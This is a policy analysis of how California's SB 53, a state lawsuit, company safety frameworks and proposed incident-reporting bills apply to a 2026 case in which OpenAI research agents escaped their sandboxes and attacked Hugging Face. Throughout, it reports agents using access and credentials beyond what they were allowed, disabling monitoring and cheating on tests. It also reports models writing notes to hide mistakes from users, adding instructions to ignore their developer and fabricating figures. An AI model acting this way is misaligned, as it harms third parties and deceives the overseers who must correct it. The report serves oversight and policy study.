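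Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic did describe their incidents to legislators at the same hearing. Anthropic's Kyla Guru said her company had halted its testing, notified the organisations affected and brought in an outside group to review what had happened, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). This account was voluntary and was prepared for a hearing scheduled before the incidents became news.

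The act lets members of the public, as well as developers, report a critical safety incident, so Hugging Face could have filed a report. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Following a safety framework

SB 53 also requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, whether or not anyone was hurt.

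This duty probably fits the July events better than the reporting rule does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, has sections on loss of control and on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. If it promised precautions that OpenAI's staff did not take when they let the June run continue or resumed tests on July 7, OpenAI broke the law. If its promises cover only incidents that meet the statutory definition, the duty may not apply.

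The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has already accused OpenAI of breaking the framework with three model releases, though not with the breakout. As Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI says in the framework that it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI assigned no tiers when it released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

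OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law. It published evaluations under an older internal document, its Preparedness Framework, and says the newer framework explains how its practices line up with the law. This defense partly works for hacking, which both documents cover, but not for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older document does not assess.

The act requires a large developer to summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a frontier model. OpenAI may have broken that rule if it assigned loss-of-control tiers but left them out of the summary, or broken its own framework if it never assigned them. Nobody has tested the allegation in court, and the state could recover at most $3 million for three violations.

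The requirement to publish results at release does not apply to the research model behind most of the July attack. Under the act, a company deploys a model by making it available to a third party, and OpenAI never planned to do that with this model. However, a developer's framework must cover all of its frontier models, released or not.

This approach is weak because each company writes the rules it must follow. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune. A company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less, and an accusation like this one gives other companies a reason to do so. The act limits the problem somewhat by listing what a framework must discuss, but it sets no minimum standard for a sandbox.

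### Internal use and misleading statements

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could in principle have alerted the state to OpenAI's research model months before the attack.

The act does not specify whether running a model in a test is internal use. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, which suggests that testing might count as development instead. But the duty to consider models that circumvent oversight makes little sense if it excludes the agents most likely to do so. The summaries are confidential, so nobody outside the state government can see how companies have answered this question.

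Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. OpenAI's assurances about its test environments would violate this rule only if they concerned catastrophic risk or its framework, so a false claim about ordinary security would not be enough.

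The penalties are modest for large developers, since $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue even for one that barely qualifies as large. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties, and the law gives no official the power to halt a test.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or under evaluation. OpenAI was the first major laboratory to call for changes to the act, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor such models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger security throughout development to stop models getting round a company's internal controls.

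The attack on Hugging Face would meet OpenAI's definition, since the agents used stolen credentials to reach private data. Several other events probably would not. The September escape, in which an agent contacted an outside chatbot, apparently compromised nobody's confidential information. The takeover of the package server affected OpenAI's own system, not a third party's. A rule limited to OpenAI's definition would therefore not cover the earlier warnings unless officials read "could" broadly.

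In the wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI also asks for monitoring but not for a duty to tell the state what the monitoring finds. With monitoring alone, OpenAI might have noticed its agents sooner in July, but California would not have learned of them any earlier.

Constantin and Engadget describe the request as a reversal. OpenAI did oppose SB 1047, but the record on SB 53 is less clear. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that OpenAI, in its August 2025 letter to Newsom, asked for state rules to match federal and international ones and did not mention SB 53 by name. The article calls the new position a change of emphasis.

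There is no sign that the legislature amended SB 53 in response to OpenAI's request, which the company published only ten days before the legislative session ended. On November 10, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the act into practice, still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California will need to ensure. The act's own update process is limited. By January 1, 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer," but it is not required to review the definition of "critical safety incident."

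### New York, Illinois and California's other measures

Ziosi describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. Neither could have helped with the July attack, because New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits under Illinois's SB 315 start in 2028.

If the same attack happened in the first year of New York's law, the outcome would depend on whether an incident has to injure someone and whether deceiving the developer during a test counts, the same questions that decided the matter in California. The more closely a state has copied California's definitions, the more likely its law is to have the same gap.

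Illinois's audit requirement could add to SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its use of outside assessors but not to hire an auditor. If the audits extend to testing, an auditor who examined OpenAI's research environment might have asked why so many sandboxes shared a server that could make outside connections. But an audit months earlier would not have stopped the run that set off an alarm on June 27.

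California's SB 813 deals with independent organisations that would verify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 deals with standards for AI auditors. Better auditors would make audits and frameworks more credible, but neither measure is mainly about breakouts, and neither was in force in July.

| Measure | Would it cover the July incident? | When it applies | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident reporting | Probably not; the deception category is arguable | Since January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million for failing to report |
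| SB 53, safety framework | Possibly, if OpenAI broke its own promises | Since January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, misleading statements | Only statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | Since January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | From January 1, 2027 | None for July |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Audits from 2028 | None for July |
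| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Not in force in July | None for July |

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under laws that apply to any business. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others the state may name later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims.

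One claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. Much of this claim can be tested by using documents to compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not monitor its evaluation system by default, which would help the state's case if accurate.

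The other claim is public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI's agents have few known victims, so the state relies heavily on risk, arguing that a future loss of control could harm almost any product connected to the internet and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

OpenAI could reply that hacking tests protect the public by revealing what a model can do before its release. The state anticipates that reply by using the word "unsafe," which limits its objection to how OpenAI tested rather than testing itself. OpenAI could also argue that it has fixed the problem and left nothing for a court to abate. The September escape and the October report about disabled monitoring would make that argument harder to accept.

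Beyond Hugging Face, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and it cites OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, a state with subpoena powers has had trouble obtaining details that SB 53 does not require OpenAI to report. The state has yet to prove any of these allegations.

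California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a $2,500 penalty for each violation by each defendant. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments.

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, they would owe $88 million. Either way, the order about testing would probably matter more to the public than the penalty.

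The text of SB 53 suggests why Bonta used general law. A claim over the July attack under SB 53's reporting rule would have to meet the risk condition, while unfair competition and public nuisance claims require neither 50 casualties nor $1 billion in damage. General law also lets a court order changes. SB 53 does not block these claims, since it states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

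The drawback is that the suit came four months after the attack, and any standard that results will be one judge's order to one company, based on laws that do not mention sandboxes. But other states may follow. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that 15 states have jointly demanded information about the attack. It also says, incorrectly, that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July. The error would matter in court because SB 53 treats released and unreleased models differently.

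OpenAI has so far responded to the suit in the press. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out may be fair, but it is not a defence to either claim. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law.

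## What voluntary commitments require and what they achieved in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its model training for two weeks in August, though no law required it to. In the same months, it and its rivals delayed releases, published reports on misbehaving models and signed an accord at the White House. These were all voluntary commitments, which are promises a company makes about its own conduct without becoming legally bound to keep them. The companies made them quickly, while legislation stalled. On September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the November election.

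### Safety frameworks built around ability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are the two companies' main published promises about dangerous models. Both grew out of the idea that a company must test new models for dangerous skills and, if a model crosses a threshold, have certain safeguards in place before going further.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, which OpenAI is supposed to halt until it has defined those safeguards. Roughly, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

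OpenAI had not rated either model in the July attack Critical. According to Axios, Astra became its first Critical model on September 1. The framework's rules for development therefore did not apply to the July tests. An escape from the sandbox does not trigger those rules, even if the agent attacks another company, because the model's rating stays the same until someone at OpenAI changes it.

OpenAI could have changed it. By July 9 its agents had exploited more than one unknown flaw in the package server. This resembles part of the Critical definition, although that definition involves many well-defended systems, not one package server. The attack on Hugging Face made the resemblance closer. The framework probably did not require a halt when tests resumed on July 7, but there was a reasonable case for one once OpenAI knew what its agents had done.

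*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI's admission that its existing deployment evaluations had not captured unwanted behavior by a long-running research model during internal use. After the July attack, OpenAI announced that it needed to go beyond its current framework. "We now require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training," it wrote, as quoted by thezvi. That requirement would fill the gap in its evaluations, but on September 1 OpenAI was still rating Astra by the old thresholds.

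OpenAI's own staff apply the ratings. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Employees who think colleagues have broken the framework can complain under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which bans retaliation. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, notes that OpenAI promises to acknowledge a complaint within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. AIWI could not tell whether the experts who review these complaints are OpenAI employees or outsiders.

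OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no penalty of its own. California can penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for breaking its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which restates parts of the Preparedness Framework for regulators. When it announced that document, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI could probably abandon those practices without breaking SB 53.

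Anthropic's policy used to promise that the company would pause development if a model needed safeguards the company did not have. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

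The February change probably made little difference to how Anthropic handled its breakouts. The old pledge also depended on a model having dangerous abilities, so a breach caused by a misconfigured test would not obviously have triggered it. The change is better evidence about how long voluntary promises last. Anthropic gave up its firmest promise before anyone had publicly invoked it, because a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, as critics of self-regulation would have predicted.

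### What the companies stopped, and for how long

Most of the 2026 pauses were responses to incidents and did not follow from these frameworks. The exception was on August 7, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls, which is close to what its framework requires.

OpenAI describes its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The table also draws on reports from Reuters, Press Trust of India and the Associated Press.

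| Company | What it stopped | Date and length | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal Astra work that did not meet tighter controls | From August 7 | Probably, since Astra's release began on September 3 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; announced August 18 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until August 28 | Yes |
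| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Announced by September 25 | Unclear; OpenAI set a condition, not a date |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; reported September 28 | Unclear |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations | Disclosed August 31 | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; disclosed August 31 | Apparently |

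OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. The chatbot escaped 23 days later, on September 20, so the August pauses had not solved the problem. OpenAI's next pause was broader. Press Trust of India linked it to the chatbot escape, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer.

OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and no outsider has to agree. On October 29, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described what the company's monitors had been finding in internal traffic, so staff were evidently using some models by then. This does not show whether training of the most capable models had restarted.

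OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example of self-restraint in the record. According to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a planned launch even though no American law required it to and there were no reports that the problem had hurt anyone. Companies gave up less in the earlier pauses, because a company can lose two weeks of training without losing its place in the market.

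### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps to slow frontier AI development: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among the companies, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the proposal.

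METR and Redwood had to wait for an invitation after the attack. An evaluator working inside the laboratory would not need one, and might have asked on June 27 why a run that had set off an alarm was still going.

How much an evaluator can help depends on the terms they work under. An evaluator who sees only models meant for release would have missed July's research model. An evaluator who needs permission to publish faces the same pressure that Wijk and colleagues described, possibly for years instead of six days. An evaluator with full access but no power to stop a run could still tell the board or the public, which would at least make it harder for a company to overlook a warning. It is unclear whether either company has such evaluators yet.

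### How OpenAI decides what to disclose

OpenAI developed its disclosure policy in response to an incident it had not made public. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that officials had known about it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. It then promised criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

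The result was OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16. Misalignment here means behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. There is no minimum amount of harm. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

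- OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further investigation within six business days.
- It aims to publish cases that need some technical review within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, which may involve notifying third parties or a wider safety review, have no fixed timetable.

OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the last track, which has no deadline. The company has therefore set deadlines only for cases simpler than the kind that started the debate. Complex investigations take longer, but OpenAI could promise a short first notice and a full report later.

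The deadlines would not have protected Hugging Face anyway. Staff found the package server under unknown control on Sunday, July 5. If OpenAI had classed this as a simple case and started counting that day, the six-business-day deadline would have fallen on July 13, the day Hugging Face shut the agents out. A deadline of twelve business days would have fallen on July 21, the day OpenAI acknowledged the attack. Public reports can help other developers learn from an incident, but a company in danger needs a private warning within hours.

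The framework is still broader than existing law in the incidents it covers. SB 53 covers most incidents only if they cause death, injury or enormous damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki episode also fits none of the categories in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Reports under that code go to officials, while OpenAI's go to the public.

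### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI released six reports with the framework. Two involved the summaries that a model writes for itself to continue a long task. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model in the Astra family had added instructions to ignore its developer. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling itself to hide mistakes from users. In another report, a model looking for earnings figures found other people's access keys online and used them without permission. It still could not get the figures, so it made them up, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

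The other three cases were more like the one in July. In one, a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite it as a source. In another, agents in separate training runs left one another messages on the package server. In the third, agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open one another's files, so they shared them through a public website, even though their task allowed only local files.

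Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates for two of the cases. The Astra-family model added its instructions on July 18. OpenAI found them on August 9 and published them 38 days later. The main access-key incident happened on May 15, and OpenAI found it ten days later but did not publish it for almost four months. These delays predate the framework, so they did not breach it, but OpenAI will have to work faster than this to meet its own targets.

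Mediafax also reports that OpenAI's monitors detected the concealment behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's. If the monitors worked equally well on both models, the behaviour became about one-eighth as common. The rate could also have fallen because the newer model was better at hiding the behaviour, and nobody outside OpenAI can yet rule that out.

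The reports also describe repairs. OpenAI says it fixed the file system behind the spreadsheet case, turned off live internet access during training, and now treats such uploads as highest-priority incidents. The agent that contacted the outside chatbot got past the network filter four days after OpenAI published this. OpenAI disclosed that escape by September 25, within five business days, although it is unclear whether the disclosure went through the new framework.

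In October, OpenAI also reported that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Its October 29 post described several layers of checks, in which probes read signals inside the model, AI reviewers and investigators examine suspicious cases, and people respond. OpenAI never meant its first six reports to be complete. CNA notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents, including the RubyGems intrusion, only after outsiders reported them.

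In NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, calls OpenAI's process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction that could push other developers to do the same. OpenAI wants that too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and that it is preparing proposals for reporting incidents to the US government. Objective criteria would matter most, because OpenAI's own employees currently decide whether to publish reports that may embarrass the company.

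### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Unlike the older safety frameworks, the accord covers breakouts directly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to make sure the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team must check that these controls work and fix any that don't. An independent outside auditor or evaluator must also check the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company acts on them.

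If OpenAI had followed these terms in June, the team responsible for controls should have dealt with the compromised package server before testing resumed. But the accord leaves the important details to the companies. It does not name a common auditor or testing method, and the signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards. One auditor could therefore approve a sandbox that another would reject.

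It is also unclear whether all the auditors and committees exist. Four weeks after the signing, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) still described the audits and reviews as policies the companies had agreed to adopt. OpenAI's board already had a Safety and Security Committee, so a company may be able to meet part of the accord with something it had before. Crowell & Moring notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

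### The proposal for an agreed pace

Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Daniel Didech, who led the state legislators' September statement, propose a pact on the pace of development called the Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, or MAP. Third parties would verify it, according to a California State Senate press release. Bores and his colleagues argue that the laboratories have the technical expertise to act now and a moral responsibility to do so.

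MAP is a request for an agreement, so the companies would have to negotiate its trigger and penalties. A pact useful against breakouts might require every member to stop a class of tests when one member loses control of its agents, until an outside evaluator has found the cause. All members would then share the burden of stopping, but each would also have a reason to dispute whether a rival's incident counted.

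Antitrust law is a further obstacle. American law restricts agreements between competitors that limit trade, and a pact to release products more slowly could look like one even if its purpose is safety. Sharing information about escapes or agreeing on a sandbox standard carries less legal risk than agreeing on a release schedule. Government support would help with the riskier terms, so MAP depends on legislation more than its speed suggests.

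### When a broken promise has legal consequences

None of these commitments has a built-in legal penalty.

| Commitment | What would trigger it in a breakout | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A High or Critical rating, not the escape itself | OpenAI's staff, leaders and board | Internal complaints |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | No automatic halt for an escape | Mainly Anthropic, through its Risk Reports | Public criticism |
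| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the access each company grants | The evaluators | Depends on their right to publish |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework | An employee flags misaligned behaviour | OpenAI's safety and alignment teams | Public criticism |
| White House Accord | Unintended hacking or access by a model | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | The board is to see that the company fixes it |
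| MAP | Not yet negotiated | Third parties | Not yet negotiated |

A published promise can still become enforceable through laws against deceptive statements. In a federal case, the Federal Trade Commission has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The commission has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it can do the same when a company breaks its safety policy.

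Specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones. OpenAI "aims" to publish simple cases within six business days, so publishing one on the tenth day would miss the target but wouldn't necessarily make the statement false. OpenAI would be easier to hold to account if it told customers that it published every such case while withholding some. The accord's promise of an outside auditor is even easier to test, because a company either has one or doesn't.

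A company can also avoid liability by changing its promise before acting against it. Anthropic openly dropped its pause pledge, so someone who relied on the new text could not complain that Anthropic had failed to follow the old one.

The law is also a poor fit for some promises because it is designed to protect customers. Most of the July agents ran on a model nobody could buy, and OpenAI could argue that its assurances about testing that model did not affect anyone's decision to use ChatGPT. A business customer might disagree, since a company that cannot control its own agents may not be able to protect its customers' data. California's claim that OpenAI misdescribed how closely it supervised its experiments may test OpenAI's argument under state law.

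## How mandatory incident reporting would work

OpenAI's disclosure policy lets its staff decide which incidents to publish and, in complex cases, when. A reporting law would take those decisions away from the company. The law's effect would depend on which events companies must report, what starts the deadline, and what the official who receives a report can do with it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must already have happened, how to enforce the duty to report, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The goal affects all the other choices. To stop an attack in progress, officials need fast, private warnings, even incomplete ones, but they can wait months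 for the complete counts they need to learn how often breakouts happen.

### Which events count

Most of the incident categories in California's SB 53 require death or injury, which probably excludes the attack on Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has the same four categories but drops the injury requirement for stolen model weights and for loss of control. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four categories require no harm.

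However, the bill does not define "loss of control". In June, OpenAI could have argued that it still had control of its agents because staff could stop the run at any time. An official could have replied that the agents were clearly acting outside the company's direction when they used the package server to get into its network. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research group, criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on terms like "loss of control". It noted that officials still have not settled on a definition of a reportable incident under CIRCIA, four years after Congress passed that law.

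Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington published her own framework on October 7. It would have NIST write standards for several dangers, including agents that escape secure test environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes the reliance on NIST because the agency's guidance is usually voluntary. Voluntary guidance may suit testing methods, but a voluntary definition of an incident would let each company decide what it had to report.

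A law could avoid much of this argument by requiring reports of events that staff can observe, such as an agent using a machine, credential or network connection outside its sandbox that the developer had not given it. That wording would cover the package server takeovers, the attack on Hugging Face and the September escape, but not attempts that the sandbox blocked.

### Near misses and the number of reports

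Blocked attempts and near misses contain useful warnings, and some proposals include them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a national reporting hub that would start from the OECD's definitions of an AI "incident" and an AI "hazard", so it would collect situations likely to cause harm as well as confirmed harm.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Nathaniel Moran of Texas, has a near-miss clause. A developer would have to report an event that was reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided only because of luck or someone else's actions. The July attack fits the last condition well, since OpenAI's safeguards apparently played no part in ending it. It is less clear that a longer attack would have threatened public safety.

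The same bill would make developers report a model's attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, whether or not they succeed. That could produce very many reports. The UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests, at rates between 8 and 14%, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs, and about half of those included an attack on a system other than the intended target. That is about 630 reportable attempts in every 10,000 runs of this kind.

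Suppose an agency has 20 analysts who each work 220 days a year and spend ten days on each report. They could handle 440 reports a year, fewer than those 10,000 runs would produce. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control, which would occupy about four of the analysts. With this hypothetical staffing, the agency could study each actual escape individually but would have to treat blocked attempts differently.

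One solution is to require developers to report promptly when an agent escapes and to report periodically how many attempts failed. The count should include the total number of runs, because 50 blocked attempts in 1,000 runs is a much higher rate than 50 in a million. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already require large developers to send regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, so developers could include the count in those summaries.

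### Tests inside the company

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 by Moran and Representative Ted Lieu of California, covers an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Moran and Lieu cited the Hugging Face attack when they introduced the bill, but an identical event would not appear to trigger its emergency powers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

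The timing may explain this, since the bill's text is dated July 13, three days before anyone outside the two companies knew of the attack. A lawyer could also try to argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and hundreds of agents left this one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on those words instead. The exclusion applies less clearly to the May incidents, which happened in training runs. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes another obstacle. The bill covers systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the research model.

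Some exclusion makes sense, because researchers who invite a model to disable its monitoring should not have to file a report every time it succeeds. Moran's own bill has a better version, which exempts behaviour only if an evaluation designed to elicit it was its sole cause, the model was not in commercial use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in such use. The attack on Hugging Face would not qualify, because ExploitGym was not designed to elicit it. A simpler rule would exempt only what a model does inside its sandbox.

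### How the current proposals compare

Reporting deadlines vary as much as the definitions. California requires reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts New York's deadline at 72 hours. Anthropic's draft federal bill gives outside evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but Baker Botts mentions no deadline for developers. Cantwell's framework requires developers to report "promptly", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

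| Measure | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Internal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Four kinds of incident, most requiring death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if urgent | California's Office of Emergency Services | Covered, except tests designed to elicit deception |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, under a law similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | New York State | Depends on how closely it follows SB 53 |
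| FRONTIER Act, bill | The same four kinds, mostly with no injury needed | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Commerce Department; law enforcement if lives are at risk | Covered, with the same exception as SB 53 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | Resisting shutdown, concealment, loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million | 15 days from awareness | Department of Homeland Security | Excluded |
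| AI Incident Reporting Act, bill | Evasion of oversight, threats to model weights, dangerous abilities, near misses | 7 days from knowledge or a reasonable belief | Commerce Department | Covered, with a narrow exception |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Major safety incidents | 72 hours for outside evaluators; none mentioned for developers | Commerce Department | Unclear |
| Cantwell's framework | Loss of control over agents, failed safeguards, dangerous hacking abilities, unsafe self-improvement | "Promptly" | Unclear | Probably covered |

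The House Science Committee is also considering a voluntary approach. House Science Committee Republicans' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises a bill that would have NIST develop common definitions and a national database of AI flaws. The definitions would help any later mandatory scheme, but a company that wanted to keep a breakout secret could choose not to take part.

### When the clock starts

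According to OpenAI's records, a reporting period might have begun on at least four occasions. The table below applies these deadlines to each one, assuming that the law covered the event.

| What starts the clock | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26: a team sees agents with forbidden internet access | May 29 | June 2 | June 10 |
| June 27: an alert leads staff to agents scanning the network | June 30 | July 4 | July 12 |
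| July 5: staff find the package server compromised | July 8 | July 12 | July 20 |
| July 20: OpenAI links its agents to the attack | July 23 | July 27 | August 4 |

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Of the twelve deadlines, six fall before the attack, two during it, and four after it. Any deadline counted from the July 20 discovery, however short, falls after the attack had ended.

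In this case, the event that started the clock mattered more than the length of the deadline. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft allowed 15 days to report, and the July bill cut that to 72 hours, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls "probably a good call". The shorter deadline is an improvement that brings a report forward by 12 days, but starting the clock at the June 27 alert, instead of on July 20 when OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, brings it forward by 23 days. Even with a 15-day deadline, a report would have been due by July 12 if the clock had started with the alert, eleven days earlier than under a 72-hour deadline starting on July 20.

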